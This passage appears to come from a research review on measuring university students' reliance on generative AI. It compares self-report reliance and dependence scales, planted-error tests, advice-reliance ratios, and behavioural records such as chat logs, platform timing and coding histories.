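Comparing groups requires another check. Suppose students who are the first in their family to attend university score higher on Dependent reliance than their classmates. They may use AI differently, or they may read the items differently. Researchers separate these possibilities by testing for measurement invariance in three steps:

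- Configural invariance: the same items belong together in both groups.
- Metric invariance: each item is as strongly tied to its factor in one group as in the other.
- Scalar invariance: students with the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each item, whichever group they belong to.

A fair comparison of groups' average scores requires all three levels of invariance. Hossain and Nawmi found them between women and men, between first-generation students and others, and between students in and outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The CFI changed by no more than 0.002 at any step, within the usual limit of 0.01. Their sample was too small to test invariance across racial groups or for the 25 non-binary, genderqueer and transgender students.

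Hossain and Nawmi also found that in 18 of the 20 items, "Slightly Disagree" was not the most likely answer at any level of the trait, so students were not really using seven distinct options. They recommend five, as Hou and colleagues used, but have not yet tested their scale in that form.

### Why the scale has no cut-off scores

A cut-off is a score above which a student counts as, say, over-reliant. Setting one requires evidence from outside the scale that students above the cut-off differ in some way that matters, such as learning less. Hossain and Nawmi have no such evidence. Their outcome questions asked whether students used AI to achieve things such as clearer or more original writing, so students who used AI sparingly scored low however well they wrote. Students whose highest score was Strategic averaged 2.37 out of 7 for quality, and those whose highest score was Dependent averaged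 5.24. Treating these averages as measures of writing quality would wrongly suggest that outsourcing is the best strategy.

Interviews with 14 of the students gave further reasons for caution. All 14 described several patterns of reliance that changed with the task, so a single label would misdescribe them. Seven described outsourcing their writing only in the past, but they may have changed or been reluctant to admit to doing it now. One student used AI sparingly because of a disputed misconduct accusation, which the scale may not distinguish from deliberate restraint. Hossain reports that about 13% of the 361 students who answered an open question refused AI on principle, and that the scale classified them as mild Strategic users.

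Both papers assigned each student to the type on which they scored highest, which put only 17 in the Dependent group. Hossain describes a minimum score of 5 for belonging to a type, but the later paper reports the same group sizes with no minimum, so another team would struggle to reproduce the sorting from these descriptions. Hossain also warns against using the scale to grade students or detect misconduct.

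### Scales of dependence

Dependence scales focus more on how students feel and whether they can stop using a chatbot than on what they did with it. Many include items adapted from research on other technologies. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses five items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, and *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* uses 15 based on the Internet Addiction Test. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items based on the diagnostic criteria for internet gaming disorder.

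The AIDep-22 is the most detailed of the student scales. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, adapted items on phone addiction and technology use and added items on handing over thinking to AI. Five experts rated 26 items for clarity, relevance and necessity, and the researchers cut four. They then tested the remaining 22 on 30 students and interviewed them about what the items meant. Two samples of 400, both from one university in southwest China, supported four factors: emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. The four-factor model fit the second sample very closely (CFI = 0.994). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* found the same four factors in another sample (CFI = 0.955).

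The total score is harder to defend. The four factors correlated at only 0.21 to 0.26 with one another, so two students with the same total may have different problems. Agreement with every item also counts as dependence, including "Using AI to assist my studies makes me feel calm and relaxed" and one about relying on AI to learn more efficiently, so a contented user who tends to agree with statements could score high.

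Unlike Hossain and Nawmi, Wu and colleagues set cut-offs, counting an average below 2.50 out of 5 as low dependence and 3.50 or more as high. They give no outside evidence for these cut-offs, and their own data make them look implausible. The 800 students averaged 3.94 with a standard deviation of 0.39, which would put nearly nine in ten in the high band if scores followed a bell curve. The lowest score was 2.41, so hardly anyone counted as low, although 11% said they never or rarely used AI.

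Shortening the AIDep-22 can change what it measures. Alqahtani used nine items derived from it and grouped them under cognitive dependence, functional dependence and loss of control, with no separate group for emotional dependence. Wu and colleagues tested the full scale and found that students with higher total scores reported less academic self-efficacy (a correlation of −0.46), but this evidence may not apply to a shorter version.

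Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) chose not to base their scale, *LLM-D12*, on addiction criteria. Six items measure relying on a chatbot for decisions and tasks, and six measure treating it as a companion. They tested the scale on 526 UK adults who used a chatbot almost daily or depended on one significantly, so it may not work for light users. Their first quality check removed seven of the original 26 items, all reverse-worded, meaning that agreement indicated less dependence. Only one reverse-worded item remains, so people who tend to agree with any statement can get inflated scores, as on the AIDep-22.

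The companion items are of little use for studying coursework, and they translate less well. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found the same two factors but reported that some of the companion items worked differently in Spanish.

Oleas, Rodas and Alarcón Rubio (2026), in *Academic AI overreliance scale*, came closer to over-reliance as educators define it by trying to measure how far students hand reasoning and the management of their own learning to AI. They began with 32 items and four expected themes, tested two samples of 437 health sciences students at a private university in Ecuador, and ended with 22 items and two factors. Cognitive Reliance covers delegated thinking, and Emotional-Dysregulated Reliance covers distress, poor control over study and interference with academic work. Despite the scale's name, at least 13 of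 the 22 items related most strongly to the emotional factor in the first study.

The two factors correlated at 0.87, or 0.64 when the researchers let items belong partly to both. Students who delegate more thinking may also feel worse without AI, or the items may not separate the two well. Oleas and colleagues collected only students' scale responses and backgrounds, so they could not show that the scale differs from a dependence scale or predicts how students learn.

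### Is heavy study use like an addiction?

There is a reasonable case for asking addiction-style questions. Wu and colleagues distinguish intense use from loss of control. In their data, the time students spent using AI had a correlation of only 0.12 with dependence, so the scale measures more than hours of use. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that people with higher internet addiction scores also depended more on chatbots for decisions and tasks, even after accounting for their trust in chatbots and attitudes towards AI. If some students do use AI compulsively, they may need help with anxiety or with breaking a habit, as well as lessons in checking its output.

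Oleas and colleagues, however, argue that addiction models suit activities such as gaming and social media, which people pursue for pleasure and reward. Students mostly use AI to get academic work done, so calling heavy use an addiction risks treating an ordinary study method as an illness. Yankouskaya and colleagues also warn that clinical criteria may classify useful behaviour as a disorder.

How researchers adapt items adds to the problem. Wu and colleagues turned an item about feeling nervous or frustrated without a smartphone into one about feeling anxious and frustrated without AI for study. Agreeing with the new item makes a student's AI use look like phone addiction, but a student whose laptop broke the night before a deadline would also feel anxious.

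The evidence doesn't support calling heavy use of generative AI for studying an addiction. The studies rely on self-reports, and none observed students trying and failing to stop. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) says that the LLM-D12 assesses dependency and does not diagnose addiction. Loss of control is still worth measuring, but as a separate score.

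Addiction-style questions would also miss a student like Daniel, who had a chatbot write his essay but may feel calm without AI and may never have tried to cut down.

### Matching the scale to the job

| Scale | Construct | Sample | Factors | Reliability (alpha) | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Reliance in problem-solving tasks | 2,703 responses, one university in Singapore | 4 | 0.84 overall | No invariance tests across groups; thin on cautious use |
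| GenAI Reliance Types Scale, Hossain and Nawmi | Reliance in academic writing | 382 students, one US university | 5 | 0.74 to 0.88 | No new-sample test, retest or behaviour records |
| AIDep-22, Wu and colleagues | AI dependence | 800 students, one Chinese university | 4 | 0.87 overall | Doubtful cut-offs; self-report only |
| LLM-D12, Yankouskaya and colleagues | Dependence on chatbots | 526 UK adults | 2 | 0.84 and 0.91 | Not specific to study; excludes light users |
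| Academic AI Overreliance Scale, Oleas and colleagues | Delegated thinking, and distress without AI | 874 students, one university in Ecuador | 2 | 0.88 and 0.94 | No outside measures; factors overlap |

Teachers usually want to know how a class handled a particular assignment. The scale by Hou and colleagues suits this best because students answer it just after finishing a task. The answers should be anonymous, and the teacher should look at thoughtless use separately. Class-wide results can show that an assignment was easy to hand over to AI, which the teacher can fix. Dependence scales are a poor choice for this purpose because they cover anxiety and self-control, and most of a class would probably count as highly dependent under the AIDep-22 cut-offs.

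Course evaluators often compare different groups, or the same students before and after lessons on using AI. For writing courses, the GenAI Reliance Types Scale has the best evidence that such groups interpret the items the same way, and Hossain lists evaluating AI literacy programmes as an appropriate use of it. Scores could change between surveys for other reasons, so evaluators also need a comparison group that did not take the lessons. Even then, students who have just learned that uncritical use is bad may report less of it without changing what they do.

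Researchers should choose a scale by the construct it measures. Someone studying skipped thinking could use the Dependent items or those on thoughtless use, while someone studying a lasting inability to work without AI could use the AIDep-22 and report its four scores separately. In either case, they should rerun the confirmatory analysis on their own respondents, especially after translating or shortening a scale. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* used a Chinese version of a dependence scale without a pilot study or independent back-translation (having someone translate it back into the original language to catch errors). It reports an alpha of 0.799 but acknowledges that this cannot establish the translation's validity.

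## Measuring critical evaluation of AI output separately

Answers to the GenAI Reliance Types Scale suggest that a low score for over-reliance does not show that a student checks what AI produces. Among the undergraduates whom Hossain and Nawmi surveyed, scores for Critical Evaluation and Dependent reliance had a correlation of −0.09, so they shared less than 1% of their variation. The estimated correlation between the two underlying factors, which allows for random error in the answers, was −0.07. If checking were simply the opposite of outsourcing, both correlations would be close to −1.

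The result is surprising because some of the items look like opposites: rarely questioning the accuracy of AI suggestions counts towards Dependent reliance, while verifying facts against authoritative sources counts towards Critical Evaluation. But students who hardly use AI may disagree with every item because they have nothing to accept or check, and students who tend to agree with any statement may agree with every item. Both patterns push the correlation upwards, so a real negative link could end up near zero. Careless answering doesn't fully explain the result, because the two factors looked, if anything, more distinct when Hossain and Nawmi excluded 28 students who had given long runs of identical answers. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the two scores carry different information, but weaker evidence that checking and outsourcing are unrelated in students' actual behaviour.

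Hossain and Nawmi suggest teaching students with high Dependent scores to evaluate AI output, not just reducing their use of it. But in their data, students who reported more evaluation reported nearly as much outsourcing as everyone else, so such teaching might improve evaluation without reducing outsourcing.

### Four combinations of checking and delegating

Delegating thinking to AI and checking its output are separate choices, so a student can do both, neither, or only one. For example, four history students writing the same essay could each combine these choices differently.

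| Student | Delegates the thinking? | Checks the output? | What the student did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | No | Yes | Chose her own argument, asked the chatbot to attack it and looked up its objections in her sources |
| Tom | No | No | Wrote his own argument but copied three dates from the chatbot without looking them up |
| Amira | Yes | Yes | Had the chatbot write the essay, then verified every date and quotation |
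| Daniel | Yes | No | Had the chatbot write the essay, skimmed it and submitted it |

A single scale from careful to over-reliant would probably place both Tom and Amira somewhere in the middle, although they need different help. Tom needs to learn to look things up, while Amira already does that and needs to write an essay herself.

The Dependent subscale would not separate these students cleanly either, because two of its four items are about revising and questioning AI output. Amira would probably disagree with both and get a moderate score, even though the chatbot wrote her whole essay. Questions about delegation work better when they don't mention checking, such as a question about who chose the main argument. Questions about checking should refer to the output the student used. "Of the facts you took from the chatbot, how many did you look up?" would show that Tom checked none of his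 three, while a question about how often he checks AI output in general might not.

Students in Hossain and Nawmi's survey reported critically evaluating AI output more than depending on it. They averaged 2.64 out of 7 for Dependent reliance, about half their average for Critical Evaluation. One interviewee, whom they call Tyler, said that he used AI only as a last resort and went back to the textbook because "I'm kind of trying to disprove it". Tyler may well do this, but conscientious students are expected to check AI output, so the high Critical Evaluation scores could also reflect what students think they ought to say.

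### Early reliance among students who value checking

A survey at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States shows that students' reports about evaluating AI output are hard to interpret. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (Manikonda, Si and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 118 undergraduate and graduate students in 12 AI-related courses, with all ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

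Manikonda and colleagues measured two kinds of reliance separately. Cognitive reliance means using AI to recall, organise, combine and evaluate information, and to solve problems or break them down. Early reliance means consulting AI before thinking about a problem, before using a search engine or before asking the instructor. Students averaged 2.76 on cognitive reliance and 2.22 on early reliance. One of the four early reliance questions is about how often AI explains concepts better than the instructor, so that measure is not purely about timing.

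After adjusting for students' other answers, Manikonda and colleagues found that a student one standard deviation higher on cognitive reliance reported a positive impact about half a standard deviation higher. Positive impact covered things like saving time, generating ideas and improving the quality of work. Cognitive reliance had no significant link with negative impact. Early reliance was linked to both more academic benefit (a coefficient of 0.30) and more negative impact (0.40). Both can be true because a student who goes straight to the chatbot may manage the workload better and still feel less motivated to learn.

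Evaluation literacy averaged 3.52 out of 4, the highest average of any measure in the survey. Manikonda and colleagues sorted the students into four groups by their pattern of answers, from heavy users who reported many benefits to light users who reported few. Evaluation literacy was high in all four groups, but on its own it did not significantly predict benefit or harm.

Evaluation literacy did matter in combination with early reliance. Manikonda and colleagues found that reported harm rose more steeply with early reliance among students with higher evaluation literacy, who seemed better prepared to judge AI output. The slope was close to zero at the lower level of literacy (0.025), but was 0.357 at the average level and 0.688 at the higher level.

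Six of the eight questions ask how important students think it is to do things such as cross-checking output with trusted sources, and another asks how confident they feel about judging it. A student who gave the top answer to those seven would average at least 3.6, above the class average, without ever having checked anything. The results therefore don't show that evaluation skills fail to protect students who use AI too early, or that they make things worse.

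The scores are also bunched near the top of the scale. Manikonda and colleagues defined the lower and higher levels as one standard deviation (0.49) below and above the average, or about 3.0 and 4.0. The "lower" group therefore still considered checking fairly important, and the "higher" line describes students at the very top of the scale. The survey provides little evidence about students who don't care about checking, because hardly any took part.

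Reported harm is a loose measure too. Its seven questions cover damage to critical thinking, loss of motivation and lower confidence in one's learning. But they also cover stress, fear of using AI, trouble adapting AI output, and worry that classmates are gaining an unfair advantage, so a student could score high because of other people's use of AI.

Students who value checking may be quicker to notice or admit that early reliance is hurting them, or students who have been misled by a chatbot may come to value checking afterwards. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations from a real failure of evaluation to help. The sample is also small for a model with more than a dozen predictors, and it comes from volunteers at one university who were studying AI. Manikonda and colleagues did not correct the regression results for multiple tests, though the finding about early reliance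 (p < 0.001) would survive a correction for the four such combinations they tried. That finding is a good reason to test the same pattern with a better measure of evaluation.

### Testing whether students catch errors

A better measure would record what students do when the AI is wrong. Self-reports of reliance are somewhat informative, but not enough to replace such a test. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment that was not specific to students, people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, leaving about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

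The Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues, in which some of the chatbot's suggestions contained planted faults, gives a more direct comparison. Afterwards, students rated how carefully they had made decisions, including whether they had critically evaluated the AI's reasoning. These ratings correlated only weakly (−0.265) with how often they followed the faulty suggestions, and the correlation was not statistically significant among the 50 students. Students' ratings of their own AI literacy before the task did not predict this behavior either.

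A planted-error test gives students AI output containing mistakes the researcher knows about and records whether the students reject, correct or report them. Because the researcher knows the answers, students can't pass by saying that they are careful. Several recent tests of this kind, and some that used mistakes a chatbot made on its own, suggest that students miss many of the mistakes.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning introductory statistics online with a chatbot designed to give some wrong answers. A Stevens Institute of Technology press release, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), gives the main figures. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem by clicking a button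 under any reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus for doing so. Even so, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for an expert to save time, but it fails for a beginner, who may know nothing that the reply could contradict. Others did not check because they assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

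*Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, by Dang and Nguyen, reports that even in a high-stakes assessment, only 20% of 211 second-year economics and management students at a UK business school identified the error in a factually wrong AI answer. Results were better, though still uneven, in a US power-engineering class described in *VArsity* (2025), where 30 students were asked to find the mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT's o1 model. Eleven found all three errors, 12 found one or two, and 7 found none. One student solved the problem independently, as teachers recommend, but didn't know enough to benefit from doing so. The student got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know how to proceed.

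Students' confidence that they can spot errors may even be misleading. Deutsch (2026) tested how accurately engineering students detected false statements by language models. Students who used AI more often were less accurate, and there was weaker evidence that more confident students were less accurate too. Frequent use may make students less critical, or students who know less engineering may use AI more. A survey that used confidence to measure skill would have ranked some of these students in the wrong order.

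These percentages are not comparable. The engineers knew that the solution contained errors, while the statistics learners had a button inviting them to report problems. Both studies therefore measured how well people can find errors when prompted to look. Students working alone without such prompts may check less.

The type of error in a test also matters. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' own accounts, found that students could spot errors that are easy to look up, such as an invented reference, but tended to miss flawed reasoning in unfamiliar subjects. A class could therefore score highly on a test made up of fake citations and still be poor at finding bad arguments. Students also can't rely on asking the chatbot whether it made a mistake, because it may apologise and change a correct answer to agree with them.

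A fair test also shows every student the same errors. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), a computer program secretly rewrote some chatbot replies to be wrong but still fluent. It did this only when a student had set up the chatbot poorly, and stopped once the set-up improved. This may teach students to write better instructions, but it would be a poor way to compare their skill at catching errors, because students who set up the chatbot well see fewer errors.

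The test also has to include correct output, because a student who rejects everything would catch every planted error without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that people adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always sounded uncertain, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that sounds uncertain in every reply doesn't help students decide which replies to doubt. In the same research, people were better at detecting errors in logic when the chatbot wrote shorter replies, so a detection score depends on the chatbot as well as the student.

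Researchers who plant errors should tell students about them afterwards, because people who miss an error may go on using it, as the practice scores in the statistics study show.

### Two ratios for advice that is sometimes wrong

When a test includes both right and wrong AI advice, people can succeed by accepting good advice or resisting bad advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a ratio for each. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer.

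Asking for the first answer makes it possible to see what the advice changed. Suppose a student and a chatbot both say that a statement is true. The student may have trusted the chatbot, or may have known all along, and the final answer would look the same. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every question on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. On the remaining questions they calculate:

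- Adoption ratio (which they call relative AI reliance) = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the AI was right
- Resistance ratio (relative self-reliance) = times the person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

The adoption and resistance scores both run from 0 to 1. A person who always followed the AI would score 1 for adoption and 0 for resistance, and a person who always ignored it would score the reverse. Only someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

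Suppose Tom answers 40 true-or-false questions, and his first answer differs from the chatbot's on 20 of them. The chatbot is right on 12 of those 20, and Tom switches to its answer on 9, so his adoption ratio is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. Tom is right on the other 8 but keeps his answer on only 2, so his resistance ratio is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

Tom switched to the chatbot's answer 75% of the time when it was right, but he also gave up his own correct answer on 6 of 8 questions, which is the same rate. His adoption ratio of 0.75 therefore shows no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure that ability, add the adoption ratio to the share of correct answers the student kept, which was 0.25 for Tom. The total is 1 for anyone who switches equally often in both cases. A total above 1 shows some ability to tell the difference, and 2 is a perfect score.

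Tom's mark would not show this. He gained 9 correct answers by switching and lost 6, so he scored 3 marks more than he would have alone. He would have gained 4 marks by following the chatbot on every question, and 12 with perfect judgement. A teacher who saw only that AI had raised his score might conclude that he was using it well.

The same calculation changes the meaning of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without any explanation of the advice, people had an adoption ratio of about 0.30 and a resistance ratio of about 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues took the high resistance ratio as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people mostly stuck with their first answer, keeping it about 70% of the time when it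 was wrong and 72% when it was right.

Other participants saw the words in each review that had most influenced the AI. Their adoption ratio was higher, at 0.39, and their resistance ratio was about the same, at 0.69. They were therefore slightly better at telling good advice from bad, though the difference in adoption was only just statistically significant. Spotting fake reviews is also very hard, and people were right only about 55% of the time on their own. A student judging advice about a subject they have studied might do much better.

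The ratios can be unreliable for comparing students because each may depend on only a few questions. Tom's resistance ratio depends on eight, so keeping one more right answer would have raised it from 0.25 to 0.375. Strong students are rarely wrong when the AI is right, so their adoption ratios depend on few questions. The resistance ratio has the same problem for beginners, who are rarely right when the AI is wrong, and it is undefined for those who never are. The measure may therefore be least informative about the students who most need help.

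Pitts and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every student the same six chances to make a mistake. But their over-reliance score can't show whether a suggestion misled the student or the student would have made a mistake anyway. Researchers who can add enough questions should collect students' first answers and report both measures.

### When the output is correct, or has no right answer

The ratios suit tasks where the goal is a correct decision. Schemmer and colleagues call a level of reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform either alone, a standard that does not include learning.

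If the chatbot is always right, the best strategy under these ratios is to accept every answer. A student who did so on a problem sheet would have an adoption ratio of 1 and no resistance ratio, because there were no wrong answers to reject. A student who verified each answer first would get the same result. Researchers would have to plant errors to distinguish students who check from students who don't.

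Requiring students to answer first also removes some of the behaviour that researchers want to study. A student who normally opens the chatbot before finishing the question cannot do so in this test, so researchers would not see the early reliance that Manikonda and colleagues describe. The procedure may also make students look more careful than they normally are, since Pitts and colleagues cite research in which people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when a prompt made them think first.

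Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, raise a more basic objection, which is that someone learning a new topic may have no first answer to give. They analysed 315 conversations in which students at Johns Hopkins University used ChatGPT during short quizzes, and replaced the first answer with four yes-or-no judgements:

- Was ChatGPT's reply correct?
- Did it address the student's question?
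- Did the student follow it?
- Was the student's final answer correct?

Zheng and colleagues' method can distinguish a student who followed good advice and still got the question wrong from one who ignored bad advice and got it right. Both outcomes matter to a teacher, and neither requires a first answer from the student to identify. Without that first answer, however, the researchers can't tell whether a student who followed a correct reply learned from it, already knew the material, or copied it without thinking. Their method also needs quiz questions with answers that someone can mark.

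Essay questions usually don't have a single correct answer. If a chatbot suggests that economic pressures caused a revolution and the student had planned to write about religion, neither is simply wrong, so researchers can't count how often students are right to adopt the AI's suggestion or right to resist it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A history student may therefore be least critical of a weak paragraph that supports the argument they already wanted to make.

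Researchers can still test evaluation in essay subjects by asking students to critique an AI-written essay. The essay might contain an invented source, a quotation that doesn't support the claim next to it and an argument that ignores an obvious objection, along with several sound paragraphs. Markers would record which faults each student found, how well the student explained them and how many sound paragraphs the student wrongly criticised. At least two people should mark each critique independently, since they may disagree about what counts as a good explanation. To test whether agreeing with an essay affects the critique, researchers could ask students for their view beforehand, then give half an essay that supports it and half an essay that opposes it.

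## Measuring reliance from records of what students did

Students may forget or hide how they used AI, and a planted-error test shows only how they behave in a task a researcher set up. Records of ordinary coursework avoid both problems. Researchers mainly use chat logs, the edits students make to AI output, the time students spend on a task, and the gap between homework and exam scores. They still have to infer from this behaviour whether a student skipped thinking they needed to do.

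Chat logs can correct students' own accounts. *It's OK Because* (2026) compared students' essays with their chat logs. A few students had said that using AI was acceptable as long as they did not copy and paste its text, but the logs suggested that they had pasted it. Two of them did not know they had, so even an anonymous survey with neutral wording would have recorded them as never pasting.

Counting matching text would not distinguish Ruth, who had the chatbot smooth her own prose, from Daniel. A researcher would also need to see the draft Ruth gave the chatbot.

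### RelianceScope: coding what students ask and what they do next

*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method for coding chat logs alongside records of how students edited their work.

1. Divide the log into segments. A segment is a run of messages about one piece of knowledge, such as how a loop works, together with the edits the student made at the time.
2. Code how the student sought help.
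3. Code how the student used the response.
4. Record what the student already knew and whether the exercise was meant to teach it.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same three levels, which gives nine possible combinations.

| Level | Seeking help | Using the response |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Signals a need for help, for example by pasting in the instructions or asking for the answer | Takes the reply as given by pasting it, retyping it or reading it and moving on |
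| Active | Specifies the help needed, for example by asking what a function does | Works on the reply, for example by using it to fix an error, changing variable names or asking what a symbol means |
| Constructive | Decides what form the help should take, such as a hint or an example without the answer | Builds on the reply, for example by experimenting with it or writing a new solution |

If a segment shows more than one level, the coder records the least reliant one. Coders also look at the next segment, because a follow-up question there can show that the student was thinking about the earlier reply.

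Step 4 requires a short test beforehand, with one question for each piece of knowledge. The researcher also separates knowledge the exercise is meant to teach from knowledge that only helps students complete it. For instance, a statistics exercise might teach the meaning of a p-value and use Python only as a tool. This distinction lets someone coding the records treat grammar help differently in a history essay and in a French exercise.

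Jin and colleagues describe one student, S37, who kept submitting the task instructions to the chatbot but then wrote the code independently. The coding works like this:

| Part of the exchange | What S37 did | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking help | Gave the chatbot the task instructions without saying what was difficult | Passive |
| Using the response | Used the reply to write code independently | Constructive |

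If S37 had pasted the reply into the code editor, the second code would have been passive too. A researcher who read only the students' messages could not have told these two behaviours apart.

The levels do not always match how much a student thinks. A student who pastes in a program and renames its variables counts as active, even though this may only disguise copied code. A student who reads and understands an explanation but does nothing more with it counts as passive. Amira, who had the chatbot write her essay and then verified every date and quotation, would probably count as active because she examined the output. The scale for using a response therefore mixes critical evaluation with doing the work oneself, and researchers who want to distinguish them would have to code them separately.

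### What RelianceScope found in a programming course

Jin and colleagues tried the method on a web programming course. Students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list app in six steps, with help from a chatbot made for the study. The analysis covered 79 students and 427 segments.

Students were passive in both seeking help and using the response in 44% of segments. In 46%, they were more active in one than in the other, so a researcher who coded only one would often have misjudged the other. More active help-seeking went with more active use of the response, but the association was weak (0.092, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Students also relied on the chatbot in much the same way for material they already knew as for new material, so they apparently did not save their effort for what they had yet to learn.

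The students' own descriptions sound more careful. Only two of the 91 participants reported having no specific strategy for using the chatbot, and most said they limited their use of it.

The study provides little evidence about learning. After adjusting for earlier knowledge, each segment in which a student asked passively but used the reply constructively was associated with a score about 0.4 points higher on a 10-point test. Each segment in which a student asked a specific question but used the reply passively was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower. But segments in which students both asked and used the reply passively, which look most like over-reliance, had almost no association with the score. The test repeated the questions students had answered before the activity, and they averaged 9 out of 10, so there was little room for differences to show. Jin and colleagues acknowledge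 that they have no strong evidence linking reliance patterns to learning gains.

Coding is also difficult. In the last round of practice, the three researchers agreed on 83.6% of codes for seeking help and 71.6% for using the response. The best language model they tested as a coder classified 72% of segments correctly for seeking help and 63% for using the response, and it did better at spotting passive behaviour. That may be good enough to estimate how common passive use is in a large class, but not to judge one student.

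Finally, the logs missed some of the reliance that mattered most. Jin and colleagues left out 11 logs in which students had pasted code from somewhere else, presumably a general-purpose chatbot. The remaining students knew the system was recording them, and its chatbot was instructed not to give the full answer at once, so reliance could easily be higher in ordinary homework.

### Time on task: the ALEKS study

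When students use a chatbot in another window, a learning platform can't record the conversation, but it can record how long they take. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million interactions from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems. A graph problem has no text to paste because the student must read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

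The comparison matters because study times can change for many reasons. If students had simply become quicker, or courses had become easier, times should have fallen for both types. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore estimated:

average log time = topic effect + calendar-quarter effect + *β* × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT's release)

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for platform-wide changes. The last term applies only to word problems, so *β* measures how much their times changed each quarter relative to graph problems. For college students, *β* was −0.0284, a relative fall of about 2.8% per quarter and 26.9% over 11 quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade (ages 10 to 11). Times for graph problems stayed stable.

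A second set of records came from an ALEKS test that US colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Students take it either at home or under supervision. After ChatGPT's release, students at home became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, but supervised students did not, so it is unlikely that students had just become better at word problems.

Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at whether students answered correctly, using questions that the test had assigned at random. Among supervised students, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44% for the drop in odds. Among unsupervised students, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if some of them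 were getting answers from AI.

The pattern is hard to explain without AI, but nobody observed any student using it. The study times and the placement results also came from different groups, so the data cannot show that the students who rushed were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Completion time is even weaker evidence of an individual student's reliance, because a student who knows the material may also finish quickly. The same caution applies to studies that treat completion time as a sign of homework outsourcing, such as one of Chinese schools. Comparing completion times between problem types will also become less useful as AI tools get better at reading graphs and operating web pages. If students use AI for graph problems too, completion times for the two types will converge and reliance will appear to have fallen.

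### Suspicion scores from coding histories

Programming courses can keep more detailed records. In a C programming course at Purdue University in the United States, students work on a university server that saves a copy of their code each time they test it. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches these copies for signs of AI use and gives each student an H-score, a measure of suspicion that is separate from the homework mark.

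The H-score rises when code uses features that the course has not taught, when a student finishes much faster than the assignment's size would suggest, and when many lines appear at once (at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute). Argus gives less weight to features that are common across the class, since the assignment may have prompted them. The saved copies are often more informative than the final submission. For example, according to Racovan and colleagues, a score that climbs and then drops just before the deadline usually means that the student was removing suspicious code.

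Average H-scores were 1.1 in spring 2020 and 0.5 in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and 11.9 in spring 2026. That spring, students with higher H-scores tended to do worse on supervised paper exams. The correlation was −0.518 on the first midterm and −0.522 on the second, which means H-scores and scores on each midterm shared about 27% of their variation. The correlation was weaker on the final (−0.311), which required less coding. In 2020, the correlation was slightly positive (0.161).

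Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely heavily on AI don't develop the ability to program by themselves. Another explanation is that students turned to AI because they were already struggling. The analysis does not adjust for earlier ability, so it can't separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

The near-zero scores from before ChatGPT suggest that Argus produced few false positives then. It may produce more now, since some students may have learned untaught features from AI explanations and then used them on their own. Course staff therefore reviewed the students with the highest Argus scores by hand, and flagged 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm in 2026. Flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three exams, compared with 73.5% for the others.

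### When homework and exam scores come apart

Many courses have no coding history or platform records, but nearly all have marks. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2026) compared unsupervised homework with supervised exams in 11 mathematics classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China.

| Course | Classes | Average homework score | Average final exam score | Correlation between homework and final |
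|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Calculus | 2 | 96.6 to 98.5 | 73.4 to 75.7 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
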